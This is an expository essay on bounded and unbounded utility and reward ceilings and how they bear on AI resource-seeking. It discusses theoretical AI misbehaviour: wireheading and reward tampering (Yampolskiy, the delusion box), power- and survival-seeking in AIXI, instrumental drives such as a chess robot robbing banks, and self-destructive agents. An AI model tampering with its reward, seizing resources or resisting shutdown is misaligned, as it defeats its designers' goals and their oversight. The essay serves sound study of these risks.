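# Can reward be maximised? Bounded and unbounded utility, unreachable maxima and the drive for resources

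## Reward, utility and what it means to have a maximum

Decision theory and reinforcement learning both use numbers to describe choice. An agent, which may be a person, a firm or a computer program, has several options, and better results get higher numbers. The agent chooses well by taking the option whose result has the highest number, or the highest number on average when the results are uncertain. This number is called a utility in decision theory, a field that philosophers share with economists, and a reward in reinforcement learning, the branch of artificial intelligence (AI) in which a program learns by trial and error.

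The rule "take the highest" assumes that there is a highest. Usually there is, but some scales have no upper limit, and others have a limit that no option reaches. This has become important in AI because engineers train systems to make some number as large as possible, and because a well-known argument about dangerous AI depends on whether such a system could ever have enough.

### Reward and return

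Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto, in the textbook chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, describe learning as a loop. At each step the agent observes the state of its surroundings and takes an action. One step later it receives a reward, which is a single number, and enters a new state. The designer decides what earns reward. A chess program might get +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a draw. A robot that collects empty drink cans might get +1 per can, and a robot learning to escape from a maze might get −1 for every step inside, so a faster escape gives a higher total reward.

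The agent tries to maximise its return, which is the total of its rewards over time. For a task with a natural end, such as a game of chess, the return can be the plain sum of the rewards, but for a task that never ends, that sum can be infinite. For example, a reward of +1 at every step and a reward of +1 at every second step both add up to infinity, so we cannot use the sum to rank them, although the first is plainly better.

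The usual remedy is discounting. A discount factor between 0 and 1, written γ (gamma), multiplies the value of a reward once for each further step of delay. If the rewards are r₁, r₂, r₃ and so on, the return is

r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

Suppose no single reward can exceed r_max. The return then cannot exceed r_max × (1 + γ + γ² + …). Call the sum in brackets S. Multiplying S by γ gives the same series without its first term, so γS = S − 1 and S = 1/(1 − γ). The upper bound on the return is therefore r_max/(1 − γ). With r_max = 1, this bound is 10 for γ = 0.9, 100 for γ = 0.99 and 1,000 for γ = 0.999.

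With a discount factor γ of 0.99, an agent that receives a reward of 1 at every step accumulates a discounted return of about 63 after a hundred steps and more than 99 after five hundred. The return of the whole endless sequence is exactly 100, but the agent never reaches that total in a finite number of steps. A finite return is guaranteed only when rewards are both bounded and discounted. Without discounting, modest rewards can add up to infinity, as above. With discounting but no limit on the rewards, the return can also be infinite, as it is when γ is 0.99 and the reward doubles at every step.

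The designer's choice of rewards and discounting can determine whether the return has an upper bound. In one of Sutton and Barto's examples, a cart must move back and forth to keep a hinged pole from falling over. If the designer gives a reward of +1 for every step the pole stays up, with no discounting, perfect balance produces an infinite return. If the designer instead gives −1 for each fall and discounts with γ = 0.99, the return can never rise above 0. A first fall after 100 steps lowers the return by about 0.37, and a first fall after 1,000 steps lowers it by almost nothing. Under both schemes, the agent does best by keeping the pole up as long as possible.

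### Utility, and why the size of a ceiling means nothing

A utility function gives each outcome a number so that the agent prefers the gamble with the higher expected utility. An option's expected utility is the sum of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by that outcome's probability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* gives the example of a walker deciding whether to take an umbrella when the chance of rain is 60%. Staying dry but carrying the umbrella is worth 5 to her, getting wet is worth 0, and walking dry with free hands is worth 10. Taking the umbrella gives 5 whatever the weather, while leaving it gives an expected utility of 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4, so she should take it.

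The numbers come from preferences among gambles. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) gives the example of a traveller who likes Cardiff best, Bangkok next and Amsterdam least. She is indifferent between Bangkok for sure and a lottery with a three-quarters chance of Cardiff and a one-quarter chance of Amsterdam. Bangkok is therefore three quarters of the way from Amsterdam to Cardiff on her utility scale. Its utility is 0.75 if Amsterdam is 0 and Cardiff is 1, or 4 if Amsterdam is 1 and Cardiff is 5. Both sets of numbers represent the same preferences, just as Celsius and Fahrenheit measure the same temperatures.

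A utility scale has no natural zero or unit. Multiplying every utility by the same positive number, or adding the same constant to all of them, changes none of the agent's choices. Two agents can therefore have identical preferences even if one's maximum utility is 1 and the other's is 1,000. Knowing that a machine's utility has a ceiling of a million doesn't help us judge how hard the machine is to satisfy.

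Rewards can't be changed quite as freely. In a task that never ends, adding a constant c to every reward adds c/(1 − γ) to the value of every state, so the agent's choices don't change. In a task that can end, the same change may ruin the intended incentive. If we add 2 to each reward in the maze, the robot gets +1 for every step inside, so it does best by staying there.

Stretching or shifting a utility scale that has a ceiling moves the ceiling but can't remove it. Giving a ceiling to a scale without one requires bending the scale, and that changes what the agent will do. A stock example in writing on AI risk is an agent that cares only about the number n of paperclips made. Suppose this agent can have either one paperclip for sure or an even chance of nine paperclips or none. If its utility is n, the gamble has an expected utility of 4.5 and the sure paperclip has a utility of 1, so it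 gambles. If its utility is n/(n+1), the gamble has an expected utility of 0.45 and the sure paperclip has a utility of 0.5, so it takes the sure paperclip. Both functions always rank more paperclips above fewer. They differ only in the choices they lead to under risk, which is what much of the argument over bounded utility is about.

### Supremum and maximum

A utility function is bounded if its values never exceed some finite number and never fall below another. A bounded function need not have a greatest value. Suppose the utility of n paperclips is n/(n+1). One paperclip gives 1/2, two give 2/3, three give 3/4, and a thousand give about 0.999. The function is bounded because its values stay between 0 and 1, but it has no maximum because n + 1 paperclips are always better than n. *Uncommon Utilitarianism #3*, a forum post, is therefore mistaken in treating a bounded utility function as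 one that "has a maximum and minimum value".

Mathematicians distinguish between a supremum and a maximum. The supremum is the smallest number that no achievable value exceeds, and it is also a maximum if some available option achieves it. The function n/(n+1) has a supremum of 1 but no maximum. The function min(n, 100)/100, where "min" means the smaller of the two numbers, rises by 0.01 with each paperclip until it reaches 1 at the hundredth, then stays there. Its supremum is also 1, but this is a maximum, so an agent with a hundred paperclips has as much utility as an agent with a million.

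Under that definition, whether a maximum exists depends on which options are available. If there is only enough wire for a thousand paperclips, n/(n+1) has a maximum of 1,000/1,001, and n has a maximum of 1,000. Any finite list of options has a best member, or several tied for best, so the puzzles about missing maxima arise only when there are infinitely many options. In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) assumes a finite set of possible outcomes, notes that utilities are then necessarily bounded, and rescales them to run from 0 to 1.

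### Four cases

Combining the scale with the options gives four situations, and arguments about "maximising" agents often go wrong by treating one of them as another.

Utility may have no upper limit. For a saver who values every extra pound exactly as much as the last, a larger balance is always better. Every balance is still finite, and so is its value, as a commenter on *Uncommon Utilitarianism #3* pointed out about counting paperclips. Infinities arise with gambles such as the St Petersburg game, whose prizes grow so fast that its expected value is infinite.

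There may be a ceiling that the agent approaches but never reaches. A basketball player who misses her first free throw and scores every one after that has a success rate of n/(n+1), where n is the number of baskets. She can never reach 100%, but each basket still improves her rate. The improvements shrink quickly, with the tenth basket adding about 0.9 percentage points and the hundredth about 0.01. Economists often model the utility of money with a function of this general shape, for example under constant absolute risk aversion (CARA).

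An agent may be able to reach its maximum utility but never be certain that it has. Someone leaving for a holiday wants the front door locked, and her utility is 1 if it is locked and 0 if it isn't. The door may well be locked, in which case she has all she wanted. But her expected utility is her probability that the door is locked, which might be 0.99 after she turns the key, 0.999 after she tries the handle, and slightly higher if she walks back from the gate to try it again. So her utility has a maximum over outcomes, but her expected utility may have only a supremum over the actions she can choose.

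In a footnote to *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) gives an AI version of the locked door example. An agent with the goal of making 32 paperclips has made them, but it could still use extra resources to test repeatedly that there are 32 and that they meet the specification. Each test is worth far less than the one before, but Bostrom argues that the agent would keep testing as long as no alternative action had a higher expected utility.

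Finally, the agent may reach the maximum with certainty. For example, a café loyalty card has ten boxes, and after the tenth stamp the customer can see that the card is full and there is no room for an eleventh. This is strict saturation, where further success adds nothing. The basketball player's rate saturates only in the looser sense that further success adds almost nothing. Strict saturation requires a probability of exactly 1, and even a customer with a full card might doubt that the café will honour it, so this form may be easier to find in a model than in the world.

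### Why resources come into it

An instrumental goal is something an agent pursues for the sake of something else, as most people pursue money. The AI researcher Steve Omohundro made such goals central to the discussion of AI risk. Omohundro (2007), in *The Basic AI Drives*, argued that advanced systems of almost any design would show certain "drives", meaning tendencies that are present unless someone explicitly counteracts them, including a drive to acquire resources. His standard example, used again in *Rational agents have universal drives* (Omohundro, 2013), is a robot built only to win chess games. More computing power would help it win, and so would money for chess books and tutors, so the robot has a reason to break into computers and rob banks even though its goal looks harmless. Bostrom's instrumental convergence thesis states the general claim that some intermediate goals raise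 the chances of achieving a wide range of final goals, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. Acquiring matter, energy and computing time is one such intermediate goal because, with good enough technology, these resources can serve almost any purpose. Even an agent that cared only about one small region of space could use resources from outside to defend it.

The inference in that thesis can be challenged. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) separates three claims: that resources would help with many goals, that agents will pursue them, and that agents will pursue them to a catastrophic degree. Thorstad writes that money would serve many of his own goals, but that he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. Tarsney is more sympathetic and finds some truth in the idea that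 power is useful for most goals. He doubts how much it predicts, because without knowing an agent's final goals, we often cannot say which of its options gives it more power.

Ceilings matter to this dispute because the argument for resource-seeking assumes there is room for improvement. Omohundro assumes that more resources usually allow better outcomes. That is always true for the saver with no ceiling, but not for the customer with the full loyalty card, at least as far as the card goes. The traveller at her front door could still remove a little doubt, and whether she walks back depends on how much effort the walk takes and what else she would like to do with the time.

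There are therefore two separate questions. One is whether a best choice exists, which depends on whether any available option attains the supremum of expected utility. The other is whether an upper limit on utility makes an agent near that limit stop caring about further resources, or whether the agent keeps gathering them to gain the last fraction. A machine with an expected utility of 0.999999 on a scale that ends at 1 may have no best option, because another check would always help, even though the machine has almost nothing to gain from that check.

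## Where the top of a reward signal lies

An agent's reward usually has an upper limit, even though numbers do not, because of the form in which the agent receives it. The limit is part of the definition in a mathematical model, and in a computer it comes from the size of the memory that holds the number.

### AIXI and its finite list of rewards

The best-known mathematical model of a reward-maximising agent is AIXI. Hutter (2003), in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, describes it as an ideal learner with unlimited computing power and no prior knowledge of its surroundings. At each step AIXI takes an action and receives a percept, made up of an observation, such as a camera image, and a reward. It treats its surroundings as an unknown computer program that turns actions into percepts. It considers every possible program, rules out those that don't fit its experience so far, and weights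 the rest by length, halving the weight for each extra bit. It then takes the action with the highest expected total reward. No real computer can do this, but researchers use AIXI to work out what an agent would do if it had a goal and all the intelligence it needed.

Hutter assumes that every reward lies between 0 and some number r_max, that there are finitely many possible percepts and actions, and that the agent plans over a finite number of steps. Bounded rewards and a finite set of percepts guarantee that expected rewards exist, and a finite set of actions guarantees that one of them is best. Heinisch, in *Universal agents and utility functions* (2012), points out that the bound on rewards follows from the finite number of percepts. The reward is part of the percept, so a finite set of percepts contains only finitely many rewards. One of these must be the greatest, so AIXI's reward has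 a maximum and not just a supremum.

How far ahead the agent plans also matters. Hutter imagines an agent that earns l days of holiday by working √l days in a row. Each day of holiday gives a reward of 1 and each day of work gives 0. With a lifetime of 110 days, the agent does best by working for 10 days and then resting for 100, which gives a total reward of 100. Alternating between two days of work and four days off would give about 73. The longer the lifetime, the longer the agent should work before resting. An agent that plans over an endless future keeps putting off its holiday, so it works for ever and gets a total reward of 0, the lowest possible.

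Maximising the average reward per step doesn't help, because any finite number of wasted steps leaves the average over an infinite run unchanged. An agent could idle for a million years and still get the best possible score. Discounting works, but the discount factor fixes roughly how far ahead the agent looks, which is about 100 steps when γ is 0.99. Hutter would rather not choose such a number, and also considers a horizon that grows with the agent's age, since people of age k seldom plan more than about k years ahead.

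In *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) replace the theory's reward with a utility function over everything the agent does and perceives. They prove that a best policy still exists if this function is continuous, which roughly means that differences in the distant future matter less and less. Heinisch notes that with finitely many percepts and a finite horizon, expected utility is always finite, even if the formula for utility has no upper limit. In *Convergence of Expected Utility For Universal AI*, de Blanc (2009) proved that without those restrictions, and under some further assumptions, unbounded utility leaves expected utility undefined. Hibbard (2015) argues in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* that AI theory can do without infinite sets because the universe is finite.

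### A number in memory

A computer can only store its reward in a register, a piece of memory with a fixed number of bits. Eight bits can form 256 patterns, so an eight-bit register that counts up from 0 can't go past 255. With 64 bits, the largest whole number is about 1.8 × 10¹⁹.

What happens when a reward total reaches its maximum depends on the number format. In the simplest kind of computer arithmetic, adding 1 to a full register gives 0, so an agent that earned one more point would see its total fall to 0. The 64-bit floating-point format, which many programs use for fractions, reaches about 1.8 × 10³⁰⁸, but the gaps between the numbers it can represent widen as the numbers grow. A counter in this format that goes up by 1 stops at 2⁵³, or about 9 × 10¹⁵, because the next available number is 2 higher and the computer rounds the sum back down.

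A sufficiently capable machine might build a bigger register. Yampolskiy, in *Utility function security in artificially intelligent agents* (2014), suggests that a machine that pursues reward too strongly could turn all the matter in the universe into memory for an ever larger number. Yampolskiy treats this as a form of wireheading, in which a machine obtains its reward directly instead of doing what its designers wanted. He calls reward obtained this way counterfeit utility, and compares it to forging money or hacking into a school's computers to change a grade. The word "wireheading" comes from experiments in the 1950s in which rats with electrodes in their brains pressed a lever to stimulate themselves and neglected food and water.

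Omohundro thinks that most advanced systems would resist this temptation. In Omohundro (2009), *AGI-08 Talk*, the chess robot has a register that counts its wins. The robot can increase this number without playing any chess, which helps if its utility function is to make the number as big as possible, but not if it is to win games in the world. In a passage that Yampolskiy quotes, Omohundro adds that a robot that values winning games would predict that a version of itself that tampers with the counter wins fewer games, so it would work hard to avoid becoming one. Daniel Dewey similarly argued that an agent judges any change to its utility function by its current one, and that the change is usually bad by that standard.

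Yampolskiy replies that no agent can perfectly predict the effects of rewriting itself. He argues that a machine that is right 99% of the time but makes trillions of decisions a second will go wrong as soon as someone turns it on. That overstates the danger, because it assumes that the machine constantly considers rewriting itself and takes no special care when it does. But Yampolskiy is right that wanting to keep a goal doesn't guarantee keeping it.

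Much of this dispute depends on what the objective refers to. Suppose the chess robot's register has eight bits and holds 255. If the robot cares about the number in that particular register, it has reached its maximum, and a number stored elsewhere is worth nothing to it. If it cares about having the largest possible number as its score, a ninth bit would allow 511 and a tenth 1,023, so it has a use for all the matter it can get. If it cares about winning games, it might add a few bits to keep its count accurate, but it would have no reason to write in a number that was too high.

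AIXI is like the robot that cares about one register, because its definition includes the list of possible rewards and no action can produce a reward outside that list. Yampolskiy's scenario requires an agent that cares about numbers in the abstract, and even that agent would eventually run out of storage. If each of the roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms in the observable universe stored one bit, binary counting would stop at a finite number. The agent might do better to change the notation, since 9^(9^9) fits in a few bytes and stands for a number with about 370 million digits.

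A designer can write down any of these objectives, but it is harder to know which one a machine would learn from experience. As long as the register never fills up and nobody tampers with it, a higher count, a bigger number and more games won all occur together, so training does little to favour one objective over another.

Yampolskiy also describes a real program that easily reached the top of its scale. Eurisko, which Douglas Lenat built in the late 1970s, could change its own rules for judging what was worth doing. Lenat sometimes left it running overnight and found in the morning that it had shut itself off. It had come to rate making no errors as highly as making discoveries, and it could keep its errors at zero, the lowest possible number, by doing nothing.

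### The delusion box

An agent whose reward has a fixed maximum doesn't need a bigger register if it can give itself that maximum. In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011), Ring and Orseau model this with a "delusion box", an imaginary device between the agent and the world. At each step, the agent can program the box to replace its next observation with anything it likes. Ring and Orseau compare four agents based on AIXI, each with a different goal.

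The reinforcement-learning agent maximises reward, which lies between 0 and 1 and arrives as part of its observation, so it sets the box to give it 1 at every step. The goal-seeking agent is designed to get observations showing, as soon as possible, that it has achieved some goal, so it has the box display the shortest sequence that would count as success. The prediction-seeking agent scores a point whenever it predicts its next observation correctly, so it has the box produce observations that are easy to predict. Only the knowledge-seeking agent avoids constant use of the box, because it is designed to rule out as many theories of the world as it can, and the box would cut it off from the information it needs.

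Ring and Orseau give arguments for these claims, not full proofs, but the argument about the reinforcement-learning agent includes a useful calculation. Suppose the agent assigns probability p to the existence of a working box, and expects an average reward of r̄ if the box exists but goes unused. Using the box is worth at least p, because the agent gets 1 if the box works and can't get less than 0 if it doesn't. Not using the box is worth at most p × r̄ + (1 − p) × 1, because the reward can't exceed 1 in a world without a box. The agent will therefore use the box once p exceeds 1/(2 − r̄). If r̄ is 0.5, any probability above two thirds is enough. If r̄ is 0.9, the agent may need to be about 91% sure, because the box can add little to its reward.

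The calculation depends on the maximum reward being 1. If rewards had no upper limit and the box could display any number, the agent would have no best setting for it, because a higher number would always give more reward.

Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*, propose an agent that uses rewards as evidence about a utility function it has to learn. A constraint on the agent's actions removes its incentive to tamper with that evidence. Hibbard would define utility over the agent's model of the world instead of its raw observations. A commenter on Heinisch's essay raised the difficulty that the agent has only its senses for telling real success from apparent success.

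Ring and Orseau then remove the assumption that the agent is safe while it uses the box. In their simplest case, the world can turn the agent into a "simpleton" that always receives 0. As long as its code is intact, the reinforcement-learning agent can give itself 1 at every step, so its reward is 1 exactly when it has survived. Its best behaviour is therefore that of an agent whose only goal is survival. It can't make any single reward bigger, but it can try to keep the rewards coming. Wyeth and Hutter cite Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022) to support the view that AIXI would seek power whatever rewards its creators chose.

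### What death is worth

The survival result depends on where zero lies in the range of rewards. Some programs AIXI considers get stuck and never produce another percept, so the probabilities it assigns to its possible next percepts can add up to less than 1. Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, interpret the shortfall as the agent's probability of dying. They prove that, for this kind of agent, dying has the same value as entering a state where the reward is always 0.

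Nobody chose that 0 as the value of death, but it strongly affects what an agent does. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, death is the worst possible outcome. Martin and colleagues prove that an agent that knows how its environment works will then avoid any action that is certain to kill it, provided that some other action has a value above 0. If all rewards are negative, the same agent will choose certain death whenever it is available, because on a scale from −1 to 0 death gives the maximum reward at every future step. If rewards range from −1 to 1, the choice depends on whether the agent expects its remaining rewards to add up to more or less than 0.

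Shifting every reward by the same amount can change the best policy here because death ends the task, as the exit did for the robot in the maze. In an example from Wyeth and Hutter, an agent repeatedly chooses between a safe action that pays 1 and a risky action that pays 2 but has a one-half chance of killing the agent before the reward arrives. Rewards at successive steps have weights of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. Always playing safe is worth 1, and always taking the risk is worth 2/3. Subtracting 3 from both rewards makes the safe action pay −2 and the risky one −1. Always playing safe is then worth −2 and always taking the risk is worth −1/3, so the risky policy is better. To prevent this reversal, a designer has to include death in the model explicitly and lower its reward by 3 as well.

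Martin and colleagues suggest that negative rewards could work as a safety device. An agent that became capable enough to destroy itself would do so instead of making itself more intelligent, and nobody would have to specify a trigger in advance. They admit that a suicidal agent is also dangerous and that a reasonably safe way for it to die is hard to design. Such an agent might, for example, try to get rid of anyone who could switch it back on.

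There are two reasons to be cautious about these results. First, AIXI, unlike the agent in the two theorems, has to learn what its environment is like, and it never observes its own death. Martin and colleagues show that each danger it survives makes it more confident that it was safe all along, so its estimate of its risk of death shrinks towards zero even in a dangerous world. Second, Wyeth and Hutter question whether the missing probability represents death. They suggest treating it as ignorance about what comes next and, in one version, assuming the worst. In that version, an agent with rewards between −1 and 0 would expect a long run of −1s instead of the 0 it would get from death, and would have no reason to seek that outcome.

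### An agent that doesn't know its maximum

AIXI's design includes a list of possible rewards. An ordinary learning program may receive only numbers, without such a list, and a long run of 1s doesn't prove that 1 is the highest reward it can get.

Suppose an agent with a discount factor of 0.99 has a lever that gives a reward of 1 at every step. Pulling it for ever gives a return of 100. The agent has never tried a second lever. It believes that with probability q this lever gives M at every step, and that otherwise it always gives nothing. If the agent tries the second lever once and then sticks with whichever is better, its expected return is 100qM + 99(1 − q), which is more than 100 if q > 1/(100M − 99).

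If the agent knows that no reward exceeds 1, then M can't be more than 1 and the test is never worth making. If M might be 2, a probability of about 1% justifies the test. If M might be 1,000, about one in 100,000 is enough. The agent may already be getting the highest reward that exists, but it will keep looking for more as long as it finds untried levers with good enough odds.

Clipping can limit this search by replacing any estimate above a chosen cap with the cap itself. If the designer knows that rewards never exceed 1, capping estimated returns at 100 removes only impossible values, and the second lever can no longer look better than the first. But a cap that is too low can hide real differences between options. If two options are worth 120 and 150, a cap of 100 makes them look equally good.

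The agent's behaviour also depends on whether it caps rewards before or after averaging over the possible outcomes. Suppose a lever pays out like the St Petersburg game, with a single prize that is 2 with probability 1/2, 4 with probability 1/4, 8 with probability 1/8 and so on. Each possible prize adds 1 to the expected value, which is therefore infinite. If the agent caps each prize at 100 before averaging, the lever is worth about 7.6. If it caps only the average, the lever is worth 100, and the agent would give up a guaranteed 99 for it. Capping each prize makes the agent cautious about long shots, while capping only the average leaves it as willing to gamble as before until its estimates reach the cap.

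An agent can't work out the highest available reward from the cap alone. If that reward is 1 but the designer caps rewards at 5 to be safe, the agent with the steady lever can still consider it possible that another lever gives 5. By the same formula, it will try any new lever that it estimates has more than about a 1 in 400 chance of doing so.

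## The case that utility must be bounded

A designer may cap an agent's rewards for practical reasons, but many decision theorists hold that any rational agent's utility must have a ceiling and a floor, even if nobody built them in. The case for this began with a puzzle about gambling and now includes several proofs that an agent with unbounded utility either contradicts itself or cannot compare its options.

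### The St Petersburg game

In 1713 the mathematician Nicolas Bernoulli described a lottery. In the usual version, a player tosses a fair coin until it lands heads. The prize is $2 if this happens on the first toss, $4 on the second, and $2ⁿ on the nth. The nth prize has a probability of 1/2ⁿ, and the expected prize is infinite, as it was for the lever that paid out on the same pattern. A player who cared only about expected winnings would give everything he owned for a ticket. Yet the game pays no more than $4 three times out of four, and most people would offer only a few dollars.

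In 1738 Daniel Bernoulli, Nicolas's cousin, proposed that people judge money by its usefulness, or utility, which grows more slowly than the amount. He measured utility with the logarithm, so every doubling of a sum adds the same utility. If each doubling counts as one unit and we ignore what the player already owns, a prize of $2ⁿ is worth n units. The game is then worth 1/2 + 2/4 + 3/8 + 4/16 + … = 2 units, the same as receiving $4 for certain.

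The logarithm grows slowly, but it has no upper limit. In 1934 the mathematician Karl Menger pointed out that bigger prizes therefore bring the problem back. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The St. Petersburg Paradox* gives a version for a player who counts one unit for each factor of ten. The prizes are $10², $10⁴, $10⁸, $10¹⁶ and so on, and their utilities are 2, 4, 8 and 16. The same trick works for any unbounded utility function. If utility has no upper limit, some prize is worth at least 2 units, another is worth at least 4, and for every n there is one worth at least 2ⁿ. A game that offers these prizes with the usual probabilities has an expected utility of at least

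Σ 2⁻ⁿ × 2ⁿ = 1 + 1 + 1 + …

which is infinite. Menger concluded that utility must have an upper limit. If no prize can be worth more than M, no game can be worth more than M either.

Peters (2011), in *Menger 1934 revisited*, objects that Menger forgot to account for the ticket price. The smallest prize in Menger's own example is about 6.3 times the player's wealth, so a player who pays his entire fortune for a ticket can't lose, though Menger thought it obvious that no normal person would risk a fortune on his modified game. Peters adds, correctly, that a player with logarithmic utility will refuse to pay a price that might leave him with nothing, because the logarithm of zero is minus infinity. But this refusal depends on the logarithm having no lower bound. A player whose utility is the square root of his wealth has a utility of 0 when he has nothing, and he would pay any price he could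 afford for a game with large enough prizes. Varma (2013), in *Time Resolution of the St. Petersburg Paradox*, repairs the argument by comparing the game with a sure sum of money. Any sure sum has finite utility, so the player prefers the game however large the sum, and the ticket price no longer matters.

*Expected Qualitative Utility Maximization* summarises a different argument for bounded utility, from the game theorist Robert Aumann. Suppose death has a utility of 0 and a long and happy life has a utility of 1. If utility is unbounded, some prize is worth more than a billion, and the agent will give up the long and happy life for a one-in-a-billion chance of that prize, even though losing means death. The agent will accept any probability above zero if the prize is big enough. If utility has a ceiling of 10, the agent will refuse every such gamble with less than a 1 in 10 chance of winning.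 With a ceiling of a trillion, the agent could still accept the one-in-a-billion gamble. Aumann's argument therefore supports a ceiling that isn't too far above the utility of the good things in an ordinary life.

A defender of unbounded utility could accept all this. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the St Petersburg paradox isn't strictly a paradox, because no formal contradiction follows from it. Perhaps the game is worth more than any sum of money, and we find that hard to believe because we are bad at imagining large prizes. But the defender also has to explain how to compare such gambles. As *Evaluating the Infinite* (2025) points out, the standard theory assigns the same infinite value to playing the game for certain and to a one-half chance of playing it, and doubling every prize doesn't change that value. An agent that went by expected utility alone would have no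 preference among these gambles. To prefer one, it needs a further principle for ranking them, and the obvious principles lead to contradictions.

### What Savage's axioms imply

In 1954 the statistician Leonard Savage set out seven conditions, or axioms, on a rational agent's preferences. The agent chooses between acts, and each act has a definite consequence in every possible state of the world. Taking an umbrella, for example, has one consequence if it rains and another if it doesn't. Savage proved that an agent whose preferences satisfy the axioms behaves as if it assigned probabilities to the states and utilities to the consequences and maximised expected utility.

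Savage believed that his axioms allowed unbounded utility. Some years later, he and the decision theorist Peter Fishburn discovered that they don't. Fishburn published the proof in 1970 and credited it largely to Savage. The two axioms that matter most here are P2 and P7. Under P2, the sure-thing principle, an agent comparing two acts ignores the states in which they have the same consequence. Under P7, an agent that finds one act at least as good as every consequence another act might have must also find the first act at least as good as the second. Wakker (2020), in *Fishburn’s (1970) P7 Implies Savage’s (1954) P7*, shows that Fishburn's slightly weaker wording of P7 is equivalent to Savage's, given P2 and two other axioms.

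The proof starts by assuming that utility has no upper limit. The first six axioms guarantee that we can divide the states of the world into events with probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. We can therefore define an act, f, that amounts to a St Petersburg game with prizes worth 2, 4, 8 and so on.

Next, we show that f is better than any single consequence. If a consequence is worth 1,000 units, we can cap the prizes in f at 2¹⁰⁰⁰. The capped game has an expected utility of 1,001, so it is better than the consequence. The uncapped game never yields less than the capped one, and P7 helps to show that it is at least as good as the capped one. We can repeat this for a consequence of any size by raising the cap.

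Let g be the same game, except that it pays 3 instead of 2 when the first toss is heads. By the same reasoning, g is better than any single consequence. Since f is better than everything g could pay, P7 makes f at least as good as g. Since g is better than everything f could pay, P7 also makes g at least as good as f. The agent must therefore be indifferent between them. But f and g differ only when the first toss is heads, and in that case g pays more, so by the sure-thing principle g is strictly better. This is a contradiction, so utility must have an upper limit. A mirror-image argument shows that it must also have a lower limit.

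The argument depends mainly on P7. Without it, the other axioms still produce a utility function, but they don't guarantee that it is bounded, and they guarantee that it matches the agent's preferences only for acts with finitely many possible consequences. It is also possible to keep P7 and give up P2. For example, an agent that ranks gambles by expected value and treats all infinite values as equal satisfies P7 but violates P2, because it is indifferent between f and g even though g is the same game with a better first prize.

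Savage's result also requires the agent to have preferences over every act that anyone can describe. *Subjective Expected Utility and Psychological Gambles* (2023) attributes the boundedness of utility to this requirement and to the possibility of dividing the states into an infinite list of events that each have positive probability. The proof need not apply to an agent that considers only a restricted set of gambles, a point that defenders of unbounded utility emphasise.

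Some writers prefer an older set of axioms, published by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern in the 1940s, which takes probabilities as given. Their theorem allows unbounded utility, but it covers only gambles with finitely many outcomes. The forum post *VNM agents and lotteries involving an infinite number of possible outcomes* shows that an agent with unbounded utility can't satisfy a version of the theorem extended to all gambles, because some gambles with infinitely many outcomes have no defined expected utility.

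### Christiano's proofs

In 2022 the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano gave a proof that doesn't use a utility function, so the difficulty of comparing infinite expected values can't fully explain these results. The proof also doesn't assume that the agent can compare every pair of options, or that its preferences are transitive (if it prefers A to B and B to C, it also prefers A to C). It needs only three properties.

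Antisymmetry means that the agent never prefers A to B and also B to A. The second property replaces unbounded utility with a claim about preferences: there is an endless sequence of outcomes, each more than twice as good as the one before. For example, suppose the possible outcomes are 0, 1, 3, 9, 27, ... extra years of healthy life, tripling at every step after 1. The agent prefers an even chance of 3 years or nothing to 1 year for certain, an even chance of 9 years or nothing to 3 years for certain, and so on without end. It also prefers an even chance of 1 year or nothing to nothing for certain. The third property, dominance, means that if we replace every prize in a gamble with something the agent prefers and keep the probabilities the same, the agent must prefer the new gamble. The prizes may themselves be gambles.

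Suppose a gamble gives 0 years with probability 1/2, 1 year with probability 1/4, 3 years with probability 1/8, 9 years with probability 1/16 and so on. We can replace each prize with an even chance of nothing or the next prize up.

| Probability | Original prize | Replacement, which the agent prefers |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 0 years | Even chance of 0 or 1 year |
| 1/4 | 1 year | Even chance of 0 or 3 years |
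| 1/8 | 3 years | Even chance of 0 or 9 years |
| 1/16 | 9 years | Even chance of 0 or 27 years |
| … | … | … |

Every replacement is an improvement, so by dominance the agent prefers the new gamble to the original. In the new gamble, the chance of 1 year is half of 1/2, or 1/4. The chance of 3 years is half of 1/4, or 1/8, the chance of 9 years is 1/16, and so on. The chance of nothing is half of the sum 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + …, which is 1/2. The original gamble has the same probabilities, so the agent prefers the gamble to itself, which violates antisymmetry.

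An agent can avoid this problem by giving up dominance for such gambles, perhaps by treating all infinitely good gambles as equal or incomparable. It would then not count an extra year of life in every possible result as an improvement. Ignoring very small probabilities doesn't preserve dominance either, because combining several gambles can push a probability below the threshold and reverse a preference.

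Christiano's second proof makes the escape more costly. It applies when outcomes can be arbitrarily bad as well as arbitrarily good, and it uses a weaker form of dominance: if every part of a gamble is worse than some fixed outcome, the whole gamble is worse than that outcome, and likewise for better. Suppose a gamble pays +1 with probability 1/2, −3 with probability 1/4, +9 with probability 1/8, −27 with probability 1/16 and so on. The contributions to its expected value are

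0.5 − 0.75 + 1.125 − 1.6875 + …

If we group the outcomes in pairs from the start, the first pair contributes −0.25, the second contributes −0.5625, and every later pair is also negative. Each pair is a small gamble that is worse than getting nothing, so the whole gamble is worse than nothing. If we instead set the first outcome aside and pair the rest, the first outcome is better than nothing, the next pair contributes +0.375, and all the later pairs are positive, so the same gamble is better than nothing.

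Anyone who thinks value has no upper limit will probably think it has no lower limit either. For example, if adding more happy people can always make a population better, adding more suffering people can always make it worse. To block this proof, a defender of unbounded utility has to say that a gamble made up entirely of bad gambles can be good, or else refuse to rank such gambles.

### A money pump

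A money pump is a series of trades, each of which an agent is willing to make, that leaves it with less than it had at the start. Decision theorists use money pumps to show that a set of preferences is irrational by the agent's own standards.

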